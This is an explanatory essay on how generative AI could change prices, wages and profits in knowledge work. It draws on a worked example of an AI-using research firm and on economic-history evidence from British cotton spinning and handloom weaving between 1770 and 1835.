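# Generative AI, the price of knowledge work and who keeps the gains: evidence from past mechanisation and from AI so far

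## How mechanisation can change prices, wages and profits

Mechanisation is the transfer of work from people to machines. For most of its history it affected physical work, such as spinning, weaving and lifting, and later the routine parts of office work. Generative AI, which produces text, images and program code on request, extends it to knowledge work, meaning jobs in which people mainly sell what they know, such as translation, programming, legal drafting and market research.

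A common forecast is that generative AI will turn skilled knowledge work into an interchangeable product, that the price of the work will fall, and that most of the gain will go to a few owners. Each of these three claims can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence. Economists have argued over similar forecasts since the early nineteenth century, usually with the British cotton industry as their example.

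### Three claims that can come apart

Commoditisation happens when a product or skill becomes interchangeable between sellers, so that buyers choose mainly on price. This stops a single seller from charging more than its rivals, but all sellers can still raise their prices when supply runs short. Computer makers can usually swap one supplier's memory chip for another's of the same specification, yet the Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, reported in 2026 that consumer prices for such chips had risen by more than 170 percent in a year because AI companies were outbidding other customers.

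A price can also fall while the product stays unique. The economist Chad Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, points out that even a complete monopoly normally wants to charge less when its costs fall, except in "rather peculiar theoretical situations". Lower costs make each additional sale more profitable, so it becomes worth cutting the price to win new customers.

A firm with a tool that nobody else has can leave its price unchanged and keep the whole cost saving for its owner. If many firms adopt the same tool and compete, the price falls to the new cost and buyers get nearly all of the saving.

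So there is some tension in the forecast. If many sellers offer the same report or translation and its price falls to its cost, those sellers make no profit. A few owners can then take most of the gain only if they own something else that stays scarce, such as the AI system, the chips it runs on or access to the customers.

### Who can receive a cost saving

When a machine lowers the cost of making a product, the savings can go to four groups. Buyers benefit if the price falls, and workers who keep their jobs benefit if their pay rises. The firms that use the machine can keep the savings as profit, and the firms that sell it can collect them in fees.

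Whether buyers get the gain depends largely on competition, because a firm whose rivals have the same low costs loses its customers if it does not cut its price. The other groups bargain over whatever buyers do not get. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, note that when workers have little power in wage bargaining, firms capture most of the gain from a new technology, or new firms enter until the gain is used up. Firms also bargain with each other. *Markups and Cost Pass-through Along the Supply Chain*, a study of US manufacturers and retailers, found that margins often moved from one side to the other while the total markup over production cost stayed stable, even during the inflation of 2022. The split of profit between manufacturers and retailers can therefore change a lot while the shop price stays steady.

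Bargaining power often comes from owning something scarce. An AI model that any firm can rent on the same terms gives no firm a lasting advantage over the others. The model's developer may have an advantage, which would show up in the inference price, the amount a developer or host charges to run a model, usually per million tokens (pieces of words). If several developers offer models of similar quality, they must compete on that price too, and the advantage may pass to their suppliers.

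### A worked example

Suppose a research firm sells market reports at cost, for $1,000 each. Each report takes 10 hours of an analyst's time at $80 an hour, or $800, plus $200 of other costs, including a normal return on the firm's capital. The firm then starts to use AI, which cuts the analyst's time to 4 hours, or $320, and adds $30 in fees. The other costs stay at $200, so each report now costs $550 to produce, a saving of $450.

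Under full competition every firm adopts the system and the price falls to $550, which is 45 percent. What happens to the analysts depends on how many more reports people buy. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Because a fall from $1,000 to $550 consists of many such one-percent steps, the effect compounds:

reports sold = 100 × (1,000 ÷ 550)^elasticity

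if firms sold 100 reports before. With an elasticity of 1 they now sell about 182. At 4 hours each, that is 727 hours of work, against 1,000 before. With an elasticity of 2 they sell about 331 reports and need 1,322 hours, so a machine that removed 60 percent of the labour from each report has raised the total amount of work. Hours stay the same if sales grow two and a half times, and that takes an elasticity of about 1.53.

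Buyers gain in both cases. Economists measure their gain by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. With an elasticity of 1, the original 100 buyers save $45,000 in total, and the buyers of the other 82 reports, who would have paid between $550 and $1,000 for each, gain roughly another $15,000.

Now suppose the firm can hold the price at $1,000. It then keeps $450 on each report as excess profit, meaning profit above the return that capital would earn in a competitive business of similar risk. Sales stay at 100 reports, which need only 400 hours. The analysts get far fewer hours of work than they would if the price of reports collapsed.

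The saving could also go to the AI developer or to licensed workers. If only one developer sells a suitable AI system, it can raise its fee from $30 to almost $480, the cost of the six hours of labour the system replaces, before the firm would return to the old method. If the remaining four hours require a licence that few people hold, the licence holders could in principle push their pay up to $192.50 an hour.

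| Case | Price | Reports sold | Hours of work | Labour's share of the price | Who receives the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 80% | – |
| Full competition, elasticity 1 | $550 | 182 | 727 | 58% | Buyers |
| Full competition, elasticity 2 | $550 | 331 | 1,322 | 58% | Buyers |
| Firm holds its price | $1,000 | 100 | 400 | 32% | The firm that uses AI |
| AI developer raises its fee to $480 | $1,000 | 100 | 400 | 32% | The firm that sells AI |
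| Licensed analysts raise their pay | $1,000 | 100 | 400 | 77% | The remaining workers |

The labour share is the part of a country's or industry's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. In this example, it falls from 80 percent to 58 percent under full competition, and to 32 percent if the firm holds its price, although the hourly wage is $80 in each case. Workers' total pay can rise even when the labour share falls. With an elasticity of 2, the analysts' combined pay rises from $80,000 to about $106,000.

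The real wage measures pay by how much it buys of the things the worker shops for. Analysts rarely buy market reports, so a lower report price barely changes their real wage. The product wage measures pay against the price of what the worker produces, which is the real cost of labour to the employer. An hour's pay was worth 0.08 of a report before the price fell, and is worth 0.145 of a report at the new price of $550. The firm can afford this because an hour of work now produces 0.25 of a report instead of 0.10. The labour share is the product wage divided by output per hour, so it falls from 80 percent (0.08/0.10) to 58 percent (0.145/0.25). It falls whenever output per hour rises faster than the product wage.

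The example assumes that analysts can always find other work at $80 an hour, so only their hours adjust, not their pay. Suppose instead that they have no other work to go to and together keep working the same 1,000 hours. They then produce 250 reports, and the price must fall until customers buy them all. The effect on pay depends on how much more customers buy as the price falls. With an elasticity of 2, the price is about $632, which leaves the analysts about $101 an hour, a quarter more than before. With an elasticity of 1, the price is $400 and their pay drops by nearly half, to $42.50 an hour.

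### How much of the saving reaches the buyer

Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price. It was 100 percent in the competitive version of the example and zero when the firm held its price. In most real markets it is neither, and Arduini (2026), in *Focal Pricing Constraints and Pass-Through of Input Cost Changes*, notes that it can exceed 100 percent.

For a perfectly competitive market, Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, give the standard formula for a small change in cost:

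pass-through = 1 ÷ (1 + elasticity of demand ÷ elasticity of supply)

The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers expand output when the price rises by one percent. Firms in the example can produce any number of reports at $550 each, so their supply is perfectly elastic and the whole saving reaches buyers. If supply were as elastic as demand, half the saving would reach them. This could happen if every report needed data from a provider with limited capacity, which could charge more as firms tried to produce more reports.

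A monopolist's pass-through also depends on the shape of the demand curve. If costs per unit are constant and demand is a straight line, it passes on exactly half of a saving. If demand has the same elasticity at every price, it passes on more than the whole saving, because the most profitable price is then a fixed multiple of cost. For example, if a sole seller's report costs $1,000 to produce and the elasticity is 2, its most profitable price is $2,000. When the cost falls to $550, that price falls to $1,100, so buyers pay $900 less after a saving of $450. Despite the lower price, the seller's total profit rises by 82 percent because it sells about 3.3 times as many reports.

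A firm can usually hold its price near $1,000 only while it has the machine and its rivals do not. The rivals still need $1,000 to cover their costs, so the adopter can charge just under that and take as much business as it can handle. *Cost pass-through* (2014), a report by the consultancy RBB Economics for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, distinguishes cost changes at a single firm from those across a whole industry. In a perfectly competitive market, a change at one firm does not affect the price, while an industry-wide change does. In most other models, too, a single firm passes on less of a cost change than a whole industry does. The evidence offers some support for this, though RBB Economics found no clear estimate of the size of the difference. The first firm to use AI may therefore keep its $450 profit for a while, but unless something stops rivals from copying it, the price will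 fall towards $550.

Evidence on prices can also mislead because professional fees tend to be round numbers, so a small saving may leave a $1,000 fee unchanged. Defendants in US antitrust cases have argued that, because of such pricing habits, cost changes never reach consumers. Arduini proves that under several standard models of competition these habits do not affect average pass-through, because many prices stay the same but a few move by much more than the change in cost. A handful of unchanged fees is therefore weak evidence that firms are keeping the savings.

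### Displacement, new tasks and the demand for labour

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the best-known account of what automation does to workers, treats production as a collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Displacement happens when a machine takes over tasks that workers used to do, such as the six hours of work that disappear from each report. On its own, displacement lowers the labour share. But automation also lowers costs, which increases sales and therefore demand for workers in the remaining tasks, as in the example with an elasticity of 2.

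New tasks are work that people are hired to do and that did not exist before a technology. Suppose clients start to insist that a person check every source the AI system used, which takes three hours. Labour per report returns to seven hours, or $560 of a total cost of $790, and its share of the cost recovers from 58 to 71 percent. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, new tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour. They attribute slower US employment growth in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

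In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a computer model of an economy after heavy use of AI, labour's share of income settles near 40 percent if no new tasks appear and near 60 percent if new tasks fully offset automation. Those levels depend on the model's assumptions, including that new tasks are as productive as the automated ones, so the 20-point gap is more useful than either figure.

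Output per worker can rise while the demand for labour falls because output per worker is an average, whereas employers hire based on what one more worker would add, which economists call marginal productivity. If an AI system wrote every report and a single analyst signed them, output per analyst would be enormous, but a second analyst would add almost nothing. Acemoglu and Johnson stress that average and marginal productivity often move together, but that nothing in theory guarantees this and automation widens the gap between them.

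Whether extra sales make up for displacement depends on the elasticity of demand, which changes over time. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, used two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries. Manufacturing jobs grew along with productivity for a century or more because demand was highly elastic. Once people had most of the cloth, steel and cars they wanted, further price cuts brought in few additional sales, and automation began to reduce employment. Nobody yet knows which phase applies to knowledge work. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how cheaper programming makes small or temporary applications worth building, but leaves open whether demand for software will grow faster than its cost falls.

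Workers can also move to other industries. Syverson says that industries with slow productivity growth can absorb people who leave industries that have become much more productive, as manufacturing absorbed farm workers and services later absorbed factory workers. He adds that this depends on how fast the change happens, since an economy can reallocate only so many people at a time. The new work may also suit different people from those who lost their jobs. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, David Autor and Neil Thompson (2026) note that US statistical agencies did not recognise data scientist as an occupation before 2018, but that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers.

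### When a skill becomes interchangeable

So far we have treated every hour of an analyst's work as the same, but the effect on pay and employment depends on which hours the machine removes. Autor and Thompson's statistical study *Expertise* (2025) starts from the fact that an occupation combines difficult tasks with easy ones. If a machine takes the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder, fewer people qualify for it, and pay rises. If it takes the difficult ones, many more people can do what is left, so employment grows and pay falls. This second outcome is the commoditisation of a skill.

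Their main illustration is two US clerical jobs that consisted largely of routine work computers could do. Bookkeeping software took over simple recording and arithmetic and left accounting clerks with the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, the clerks' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. For inventory clerks, computers took over the tracking and pricing calculations and left the counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour, and their number rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million.

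Autor and Thompson found the same pattern in a study of 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018, and rated each task's expertise by how rare and specialised its vocabulary was. Where automation had removed the more expert tasks, pay fell relative to other occupations and employment rose, and the reverse happened where it had removed the less expert ones. A one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's expertise went with a pay increase of about 18 percent.

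This limits what one can conclude from AI exposure, an estimate of how much of a job's or an industry's work current AI could do or speed up. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks were both highly exposed to the computer, so a measure of exposure alone would have predicted the same outcome for both. The same task can also matter more in one job than in another. For example, basic coding is a minor chore for a senior software engineer but makes up most of a junior one's expertise.

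Autor and Thompson attribute the decline in accounting clerks' jobs to a shortage of people who qualify, because their model assumes an elasticity of demand above one. They acknowledge that the jobs may instead have declined because cheaper bookkeeping satisfied the demand for bookkeeping.

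## Cotton spinning in Britain, 1770 to 1830

Spinners draw out and twist raw cotton into yarn, which weavers turn into cloth. In the middle of the eighteenth century, nearly all British spinners were women and children working at home on wheels with a single spindle. The work was slow, and the economic historian Joyce Burnette estimates that one handloom weaver could need the yarn of as many as ten spinners. By the 1830s, machines in factories did almost all the spinning. Historians can trace the effect on prices and profits because yarn came in standard grades and a few firms' account books survive.

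### How the machines worked

A hand spinner stretched a short length of roving, a loosely twisted rope of cotton, between her fingers and the turning spindle, then stopped to wind on the finished yarn. The jenny, which James Hargreaves invented in the mid-1760s, kept the same two steps but replaced the fingers with a sliding clamp that gripped many rovings at once, so one person could work a row of spindles by hand. Its yarn was soft and suited only to weft, the threads that run across a cloth.

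Richard Arkwright patented his water frame in 1769. Pairs of rollers, each pair turning faster than the one before, drew out the cotton while spindles twisted it and wound it up in one continuous motion. This made a tight, strong yarn for the warp, the lengthwise threads that a loom holds under tension. Samuel Crompton's mule, of about 1779, had its spindles on a carriage that rolled outwards to stretch and twist the yarn and rolled back to wind it on. *After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) calls the mule the most versatile of the machines because it could spin warp and weft in coarse, medium and fine grades.

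Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century, according to figures from the historian Stanley Chapman that Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce. With Crompton's mule it took 2,000 hours in 1780. Mules with 100 spindles cut this to 1,000 hours around 1790, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795.

The starting figure of 50,000 hours, or 500 hours a pound, is too high for ordinary yarn. A pound of coarse weft sold for 33 pence in 1769, so even if the cotton had cost nothing, the spinner would have earned less than a penny for a ten-hour day. The figure must be for much finer yarn, and the saving on coarse yarn must have been far smaller. Maw and colleagues, who collected 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machinery from 1780 to 1835, also conclude that historians have overstated the gain from the first switch to machines.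 Larger gains came later, as the machines became bigger and faster and needed fewer people to run them. The fall from 2,000 hours to 300 in fifteen years is therefore a better guide to the pace of change than the fall from 50,000.

### The price of yarn

The Oxford economic historian Knick Harley traced yarn prices through the account books of cotton firms in *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles During the Industrial Revolution* (2010). The trade graded yarn by its count, the number of 840-yard hanks in a pound, so a higher count means a finer thread. A pound of 18-count yarn held between eight and nine miles of thread, and a pound of 100-count about 48 miles. The prices below are in pence per pound, adjusted by Harley for changes in the cost of living to roughly the price level of the early 1820s.

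| Period | 18-count weft | 40-count yarn | 100-count yarn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–84 | 47 | 168 | – |
| 1785–89 | 47 | 142 | 761 |
| 1790–94 | 36 | 97 | 318 |
| 1795–99 | 36 | 77 | 112 |
| 1805–09 | 19 | 39 | 66 |
| 1815–19 | 15 | 30 | 62 |
| 1825–27 | 10 | 20 | 52 |

By 1815–19, the price of coarse weft had fallen 68 percent from its early 1780s level, and the price of 40-count yarn had fallen 82 percent. The price of 100-count yarn had fallen 92 percent, measured from five years later, when its price series begins.

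The price of fine yarn fell most because spinning made up more of its cost. A pound of yarn of any grade took about 1.1 pounds of raw cotton, including waste, and the spinning machines did not make cotton cheaper. Raw cotton averaged about 23 pence a pound in 1780–84. Including waste, it made up roughly three-quarters of the 33-pence price of coarse weft but only a fifth of the 122-pence price of 40-count yarn. These shares are approximate because coarse spinners could use cheaper sorts of cotton, but they explain why coarse weft still sold for 33 pence in the late 1780s, two decades after jennies came into use. Harley adds that the early inventions improved the spinning of fine yarn and warps much more than that of coarse weft.

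Harley removed the effect of cotton prices by following a single product, a standard piece of calico woven from 36-count yarn. In 1782–85, the yarn in one piece cost 31.5 shillings more than the raw cotton that went into it, after adjustment for inflation. This difference, which is what buyers paid for spinning, fell to 8.2 shillings in 1796–1800 and 2.9 shillings in 1816–20. The 74 percent drop by the late 1790s was close to the 85 percent fall in hours over about the same years, although the margin also covered machines, power and buildings. Most of the saving in labour therefore reached buyers within about fifteen years. Yarn for the same piece became 3.6 shillings cheaper in the decade after 1820, but 3.1 shillings of that came from cheaper raw cotton.

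### The profits of the mill owners

Many historians have held that the factory owners kept a large part of the gain for decades. In *Was technological change in the early Industrial Revolution Schumpeterian?*, Harley (2012) calls this view Schumpeterian, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who saw temporary excess profits as the reward that drives innovation. In Joel Mokyr's model of it, factories and hand workers sell the same goods side by side for a long time. The factories are too few to supply the whole market, so the price stays above their cost and they earn an excess profit. Outsiders cannot easily learn the technology or raise the money for a mill, so the industry grows only as fast as existing owners reinvest what they earn. The excess profit ends when the hand trade does, which in Mokyr's account may have been as late as 1840 or 1850.

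Arkwright's early career fits the model. He and his partners made large profits for more than a decade under his patent. But rivals were already copying the water frame before the patent lapsed in the early 1780s, and afterwards they entered in large numbers. Arkwright guessed that England had 60,000 water-frame spindles in 1784. Three years later Patrick Colquhoun, a Glasgow merchant who lobbied for the industry, put the British total at 286,000. Maw and colleagues report that by the mid-1790s Lancashire and Yorkshire had at least 210 mills of Arkwright's type, the English Midlands about 100 and Scotland about 50. Both spindle counts are contemporary estimates, and Colquhoun had a motive to exaggerate the industry's size, but the surviving evidence of the mills also suggests rapid growth.

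In 1787 Colquhoun led a delegation to London to ask for protection from Indian cloth. The manufacturers complained that some Indian goods were selling at 20 percent below their own break-even price. Harley takes the petition as a sign that the excess profits had gone. Manufacturers seeking protection had reason to exaggerate, so the petition alone is weak evidence, but yarn prices support Harley's reading. The price of 40-count yarn was already falling, and the price of 100-count yarn was about to fall by more than half in five years.

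Harley reconstructed the returns of three firms, which provides direct evidence on profits. The accounting historian Steven Toms has done the same for a larger set, and his *Network preferences and the growth of the British cotton textile industry, c.1780-1914* (2017) gives the results for two of the best performers.

| Firm | Business | Years | Average yearly return on capital | Return after managers' pay | Source |
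|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardwell & Birley | Weaving, by hand workers at home | 1777–1809 | 12.5% | 11.4% | Harley |
| Samuel Greg, Quarry Bank Mill | Water-frame spinning | 1797–1815 | 18.8% | 9.9–12.9%, also after wear of machinery | Harley |
| William Gray & Sons | Mule spinning | 1801–1810 | Average loss of £261 a year | – | Harley |
| Dugdale Brothers | Spinning for its own home weavers | 1797–1808 | 23.5% | – | Toms |
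| Dugdale Brothers | As above | 1815–1823 | 34.2% | – | Toms |
| Thomson Chippendall | Printing patterns on cloth | 1811–1825 | 22.0% | – | Toms |

Lenders to these firms usually received 5 percent, and the owners needed more because they carried the risk. Cardwell & Birley made 45 percent in 1795, two years after losing 10 percent. The Gray brothers owed more than they owned at the end of 1808, though their firm recovered and later prospered. Their loss is somewhat overstated, since the accounts probably leave out interest that the firm paid to their father, its main backer. Harley judges that returns of 10 to 13 percent included no excess profit in a trade this risky.

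Greg's accounts also weaken the idea that a shortage of money held the industry back. In September 1810 his firm had £69,047 with its bankers, two-thirds of all its assets. If he could have built more highly profitable mills, he would hardly have left that much money idle.

Harley acknowledges that three firms are too few to settle the matter. All three eventually succeeded, while many others failed, so their average probably exaggerates the industry's profits. More seriously, the sample has no spinner from the 1780s, when Arkwright's patent lapsed and excess profits should have been highest. Cardwell & Birley did not spin yarn, and the accounts of the two spinning firms begin only in 1796 and 1801. The case against lasting profits in the 1780s therefore rests on prices and the rush of new mills. Richard Arkwright junior's annual profits, which survive from 1793, trended downwards, but the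 rate of return can't be calculated without figures for his firm's capital.

Toms's figures appear to conflict with Harley's findings partly because Toms deducts nothing for the partners' own work as managers. They are therefore comparable with Greg's 18.8 percent, not the 9.9 percent. Even so, Dugdale Brothers beat the average of his sample of about eight firms a year throughout both periods and never earned less than 10 percent. The firm did not owe these returns to the latest machines. It started with jennies in 1797, although mules were already better for most purposes, and used the jennies' cheap yarn to supply its own network of home weavers, which grew from about 300 people in 1803 to 699 in 1823. Thomson Chippendall had a patented way of making patterns on red-dyed cloth, hired artists and relied on copyright. Both firms had an asset that competitors could not buy from a machine maker.

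Toms and Harley largely agree about the machines themselves. Toms (2021), in *Financing Cotton*, a summary of his book of that name, writes that automated spinning raised early adopters' profits for only a few years, until new producers entered, and that the later automation of weaving brought no such gain. *Industrialization and Profitability* (2020), a chapter of the book, finds some truth in both schools because firms usually modernised one stage of production at a time and left the others unchanged. Mark Billings (2023), in his *Book Review* of the book, stresses how much results differed between firms in both good and bad years, which is a further reason to be careful with a sample of three.

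The two disagree about why the profits disappeared. Toms, in *Capital market efficiency in the British industrial revolution* (2013), argues that cotton firms could have earned excess profits but lost them to expensive trade credit, monopoly charges and fraud. If he is right, some of the gain went to financiers and suppliers instead of buyers. But the amount must have been limited by the end of the period, because spinners had to pay their lenders and engine makers out of the margin between cotton and yarn prices, which by 1816–20 was less than a tenth of what it had been in the early 1780s.

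### The inventors

Arkwright became extremely rich, and his partner Jedediah Strutt, already wealthy, also did well. Crompton died poor, although his machine, the mule, was more widely used. He never patented it, so any workshop could build one. In 1811 he toured the spinning districts to count the machines in use, hoping to win compensation from Parliament. He arrived at 4.2 million mule spindles, 90 percent of the total. He had a reason to want a high figure, but it is not disputed that mules dominated by then.

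Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the difference to market share and the ability to defend intellectual property. Early investment in the new machinery was not enough. Samuel Oldknow, who went into spinning in the 1780s with close ties to the Arkwrights, stayed in business only because the younger Arkwright supported him. Even the elder Arkwright's patent only delayed the fall in prices by some years, after which it no longer affected them.

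### Buyers at home and abroad

Cloth buyers were the clearest winners. In Harley's figures, a piece of calico cost 49 shillings in 1782–85 and 16.7 shillings in 1816–20, adjusted for inflation. Cheaper yarn accounts for the entire fall, because handloom weaving did not become more efficient and cost slightly more per piece at the end of the period than at the beginning.

Many of these buyers lived outside Britain, and by the early nineteenth century the industry exported more than half of its output. Competing mills could not easily charge foreign buyers more than British ones, so the share of the gain that went abroad was probably similar to the share of the cloth that was exported. British owners and workers therefore kept much less of the benefit than one would expect, given that Britain had the machines first.

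This is an inference from prices, and several things complicate it. Foreign customers gained only relative to the next best cloth they could get, and in 1787 some Indian cloth was still cheaper than British. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, dates the change to Arkwright's yarn, which was strong enough to replace linen warps and so allowed manufacturers to sell all-cotton cloth around the world. Later, Napoleon's wartime ban on British goods and Britain's own blockade cut exports sharply, and continental markets reopened only after his Russian campaign failed in 1812. Toms reports that exports of printed calicoes subject to duty doubled between 1814 and 1825, from 3.3 to 6.7 million pieces. India, by then under the East India Company's control, was one of the growing markets, although British manufacturers had asked for protection from Indian cloth thirty years earlier.

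### The hand spinners

Hand spinners lost most of their work. Benjamin Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people in Britain around 1770, or 8 percent of the population. This figure includes wool and flax spinners, whom machines replaced later than cotton spinners. In 1851 factory spinning employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

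Yarn sales could not grow enough to offset the rise in output per worker, which Schneider puts at more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Hours of work would have held steady only if sales had also grown a hundredfold. The real price of 40-count yarn fell about eightfold from the early 1780s to the mid-1820s. If lower prices alone had driven the growth in sales, the price elasticity of demand would have had to be about 2.2, and higher for coarse yarn, whose price fell less. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, attribute the job losses to the limited growth of demand for yarn in the short run.

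The new jobs were better paid but hard to reach. In the 1790s factory spinners earned roughly twice what hand spinners had averaged over the century. But hand spinners lived all over the country and fitted the work around children and the harvest, while the first mills stood beside fast rivers in the Peak District and south-west Lancashire. Mill owners wanted women and children but had little work for their husbands and fathers, so whole families seldom moved. Many owners filled the jobs with orphans whom parishes sent out as apprentices.

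No unemployment statistics exist for the period, so Schneider used descriptions of local work. The writer Arthur Young, who toured England around 1770, reported spinning in more than half of the places he gave information on. A 1797 survey found only a handful of places where women had little or seasonal work. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief questioned parishes across the country. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 percent reported none. Some of this was because farms were also hiring fewer women. But among the places that appear in both Young's tours and the 1834 replies, Schneider found that more than 40 percent had spinning around 1770 and none did in the 1830s. Half of all the matched places had little or irregular work for women by then.

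These findings conflict with the older view of the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote. The Hammonds thought that workers stopped attacking spinning machines after riots in 1779 because growing trade meant that anyone who lost a job quickly found another, mostly in weaving. This may be true of Lancashire, where cheap yarn set off a boom for handloom weavers, but it is not true of Suffolk, where farm labourers' wives had no cotton trade nearby to employ them.

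Women in such families who had spun in the months without farm work now earned nothing in those months, a loss that mostly did not show up as unemployment. Their households came to depend on a man's wage that was often too low to support them. Humphries and Schneider connect this to the steep rise in spending on poor relief. The 1834 commission did not ask about spinning, but a number of parishes mentioned it when explaining why their women had no work.

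## Handloom weavers and the power loom

The spinning machines did not change weaving, so for about forty years people still wove the cheap factory yarn by hand, mostly at home. These handloom weavers gained from the machines at first, and in the late 1790s their pay rose well above a labourer's. By 1820 Britain had about 240,000 of them, but their real wages had fallen by more than half since 1806. The power loom, driven by water or steam, then took over almost all of their work.

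### Cheap yarn and the demand for weavers

A handloom weaver threw a shuttle carrying the weft back and forth between the warp threads. Each pass, called a pick, added one thread to the cloth. A merchant known as a manufacturer usually supplied the yarn, collected the finished cloth and paid the weaver by the piece. When spinning machines made yarn cheap, cloth became cheaper too, and customers bought far more of it. Each piece still needed as much weaving as before, so the machines that displaced spinners created work for weavers.

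Acemoglu and Johnson note that handloom weaving took little training or money to enter and attracted many former spinners. In an 1828 memoir excerpted in the Modern History Sourcebook, the cloth manufacturer William Radcliffe remembered his neighbours turning barns and cart-houses into loom-shops. In a passage quoted by Harley, he recalled that a father could earn 8 to 10½ shillings a week at his loom in 1770, and that whole families were earning 40 to 120 shillings in the "golden age" between 1788 and 1803. The later sums include several earners, and he wrote them down 25 years after that period ended, but other records confirm that weavers did well.

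Harley's price records give a steadier measure, the weaving margin, or the price of a piece of cloth less the cost of its yarn. This margin covered the weaver's pay and the manufacturer's costs and profit. Weaving methods barely changed before the 1820s, so a high margin until then meant the trade was prospering. The table shows the margin on a standard piece of calico, adjusted for inflation, next to the numbers of handloom weavers and power looms that Acemoglu and Johnson report. The statistician George Wood compiled the weaver numbers in 1910.

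| Period | Weaving margin (shillings per piece) | Handloom weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1782–85 | 6.1 | – | – |
| 1786–90 | 6.8 | 108,000 (1788) | – |
| 1791–95 | 9.0 | – | – |
| 1796–1800 | 10.9 | – | – |
| 1801–05 | 8.6 | 164,000 (1801) | – |
| 1806–10 | 5.0 | 184,000 (1806) | very few |
| 1811–15 | 10.1 | 212,000 (1813) | 2,400 (1813) |
| 1816–20 | 7.9 | 240,000 (1820) | 14,150 (1820) |
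| 1821–25 | 6.8 | 240,000 (1825) | – |
| 1826–30 | 4.5 | – | – |
| 1831–35 | – | 213,000 (1833) | at least 100,000 (1833) |

### Working out a weaver's income

The economic historian Robert Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, takes the calculation one step further and separates the weaver's pay from the manufacturer's share:

weekly income = (price of a piece − yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week

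His main example is printer's cloth, which came in pieces 29 yards long with 84 weft threads, or picks, to the inch. One piece took 87,696 picks. A good weaver made about 100 picks a minute while the loom was moving, but it stood still about 35 percent of the time while he set it up or mended broken threads. The weaver's effective speed was 65 picks a minute, so a piece took 22½ hours. In a working week of 47½ hours he finished about 2.1 pieces.

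Yarn made up most of the price of cloth. Between 1800 and 1814 a piece sold for 279 pence on average and contained 189 pence worth of yarn, which left 90 pence for the weaver and the manufacturer. Small changes in the price of cloth therefore caused large changes in pay. Allen's 2017 revision of the paper puts the average price in 1800–17 at 300 pence, compared with the 245 pence that cloth would have cost if weavers had earned only 70 percent of a building labourer's wage, as they did around 1770. The extra 55 pence was less than a fifth of the price, but at 2.1 pieces a week it came to about 116 pence a week, roughly doubling the weaver's earnings. Allen estimates that between 1793 and 1817 the boom raised weavers' earnings by 93 percent, to about 35 percent above a building labourer's.

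This method calculates pay as what is left over, so any error in the other figures carries into the estimate of weavers' pay. Allen assumes that manufacturers earned a modest, steady income. If they made unusually large profits in boom years, his formula counts those profits as weavers' pay. However, estimates of weavers' pay made at the time broadly agree with his. The weaving firm Cardwell & Birley also earned an ordinary return on average, so manufacturers probably did not keep much of the gain.

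### Why a slow loom was worth building

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, took up the idea of a power loom in 1784 after a dinner conversation with some men from Manchester. He spent about £30,000 on it but never built a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful design in 1802 or 1803. It averaged only 35 picks a minute, little more than half the speed of a good hand weaver.

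Allen gives three reasons why such a slow machine could compete. First, a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day. Second, the owner could hire women to run it for less than a handloom weaver earned. Third, in 1803 Thomas Johnson invented a dressing machine, which coated the warp with flour paste before it went on the loom. The weaver no longer had to stop and do this by hand, so one weaver with an assistant could run two looms. Johnson's employer, William Radcliffe, shared in the patents and later wrote about the weavers' golden age.

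Allen mainly argues that even these advantages would have been too small if handloom weavers had been cheap. A mill could charge no more for its cloth than hand-woven cloth cost, and that depended on the hand weavers' pay. He modelled the costs of a mill with 100 looms and a small steam engine, which needed about £4,500 of buildings and machinery. In his revised version, a mill selling at 300 pence a piece covers its costs once its looms reach 33 picks a minute, close to Horrocks's 35. At 245 pence it needs about 70, a speed that loom makers reached only shortly before 1822. Without the boom, inventors would have had to make the loom twice as fast before a mill could cover its costs, and Allen thinks they might never have managed it.

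The linen industry of Ulster gives some support. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, but in the 1840s Ulster manufacturers still used hand weavers, who earned about a shilling a day. Wages rose after the Famine killed many people and drove others abroad, and in the 1850s the manufacturers began to install power looms. This is good evidence that wages affect whether firms buy an existing machine, but weaker evidence that they affect invention. Cartwright worked on his loom between 1784 and about 1790, and Allen's figures show that by the late 1780s weavers earned no more than labourers. High pay therefore better explains how Horrocks's slow loom remained commercially viable than why anyone tried to build a power loom.

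### Why pay fell before the looms arrived

According to Wood's figures, a handloom weaver's average pay fell 59 percent, from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson find that real pay more than halved with either of the two leading price indices. A parliamentary committee in 1835 heard that a week's earnings bought an average of 281 pounds of food (flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat) in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–25. The weavers had petitioned for help, so they had reason to exaggerate, but people with no sympathy for them reported the same decline.

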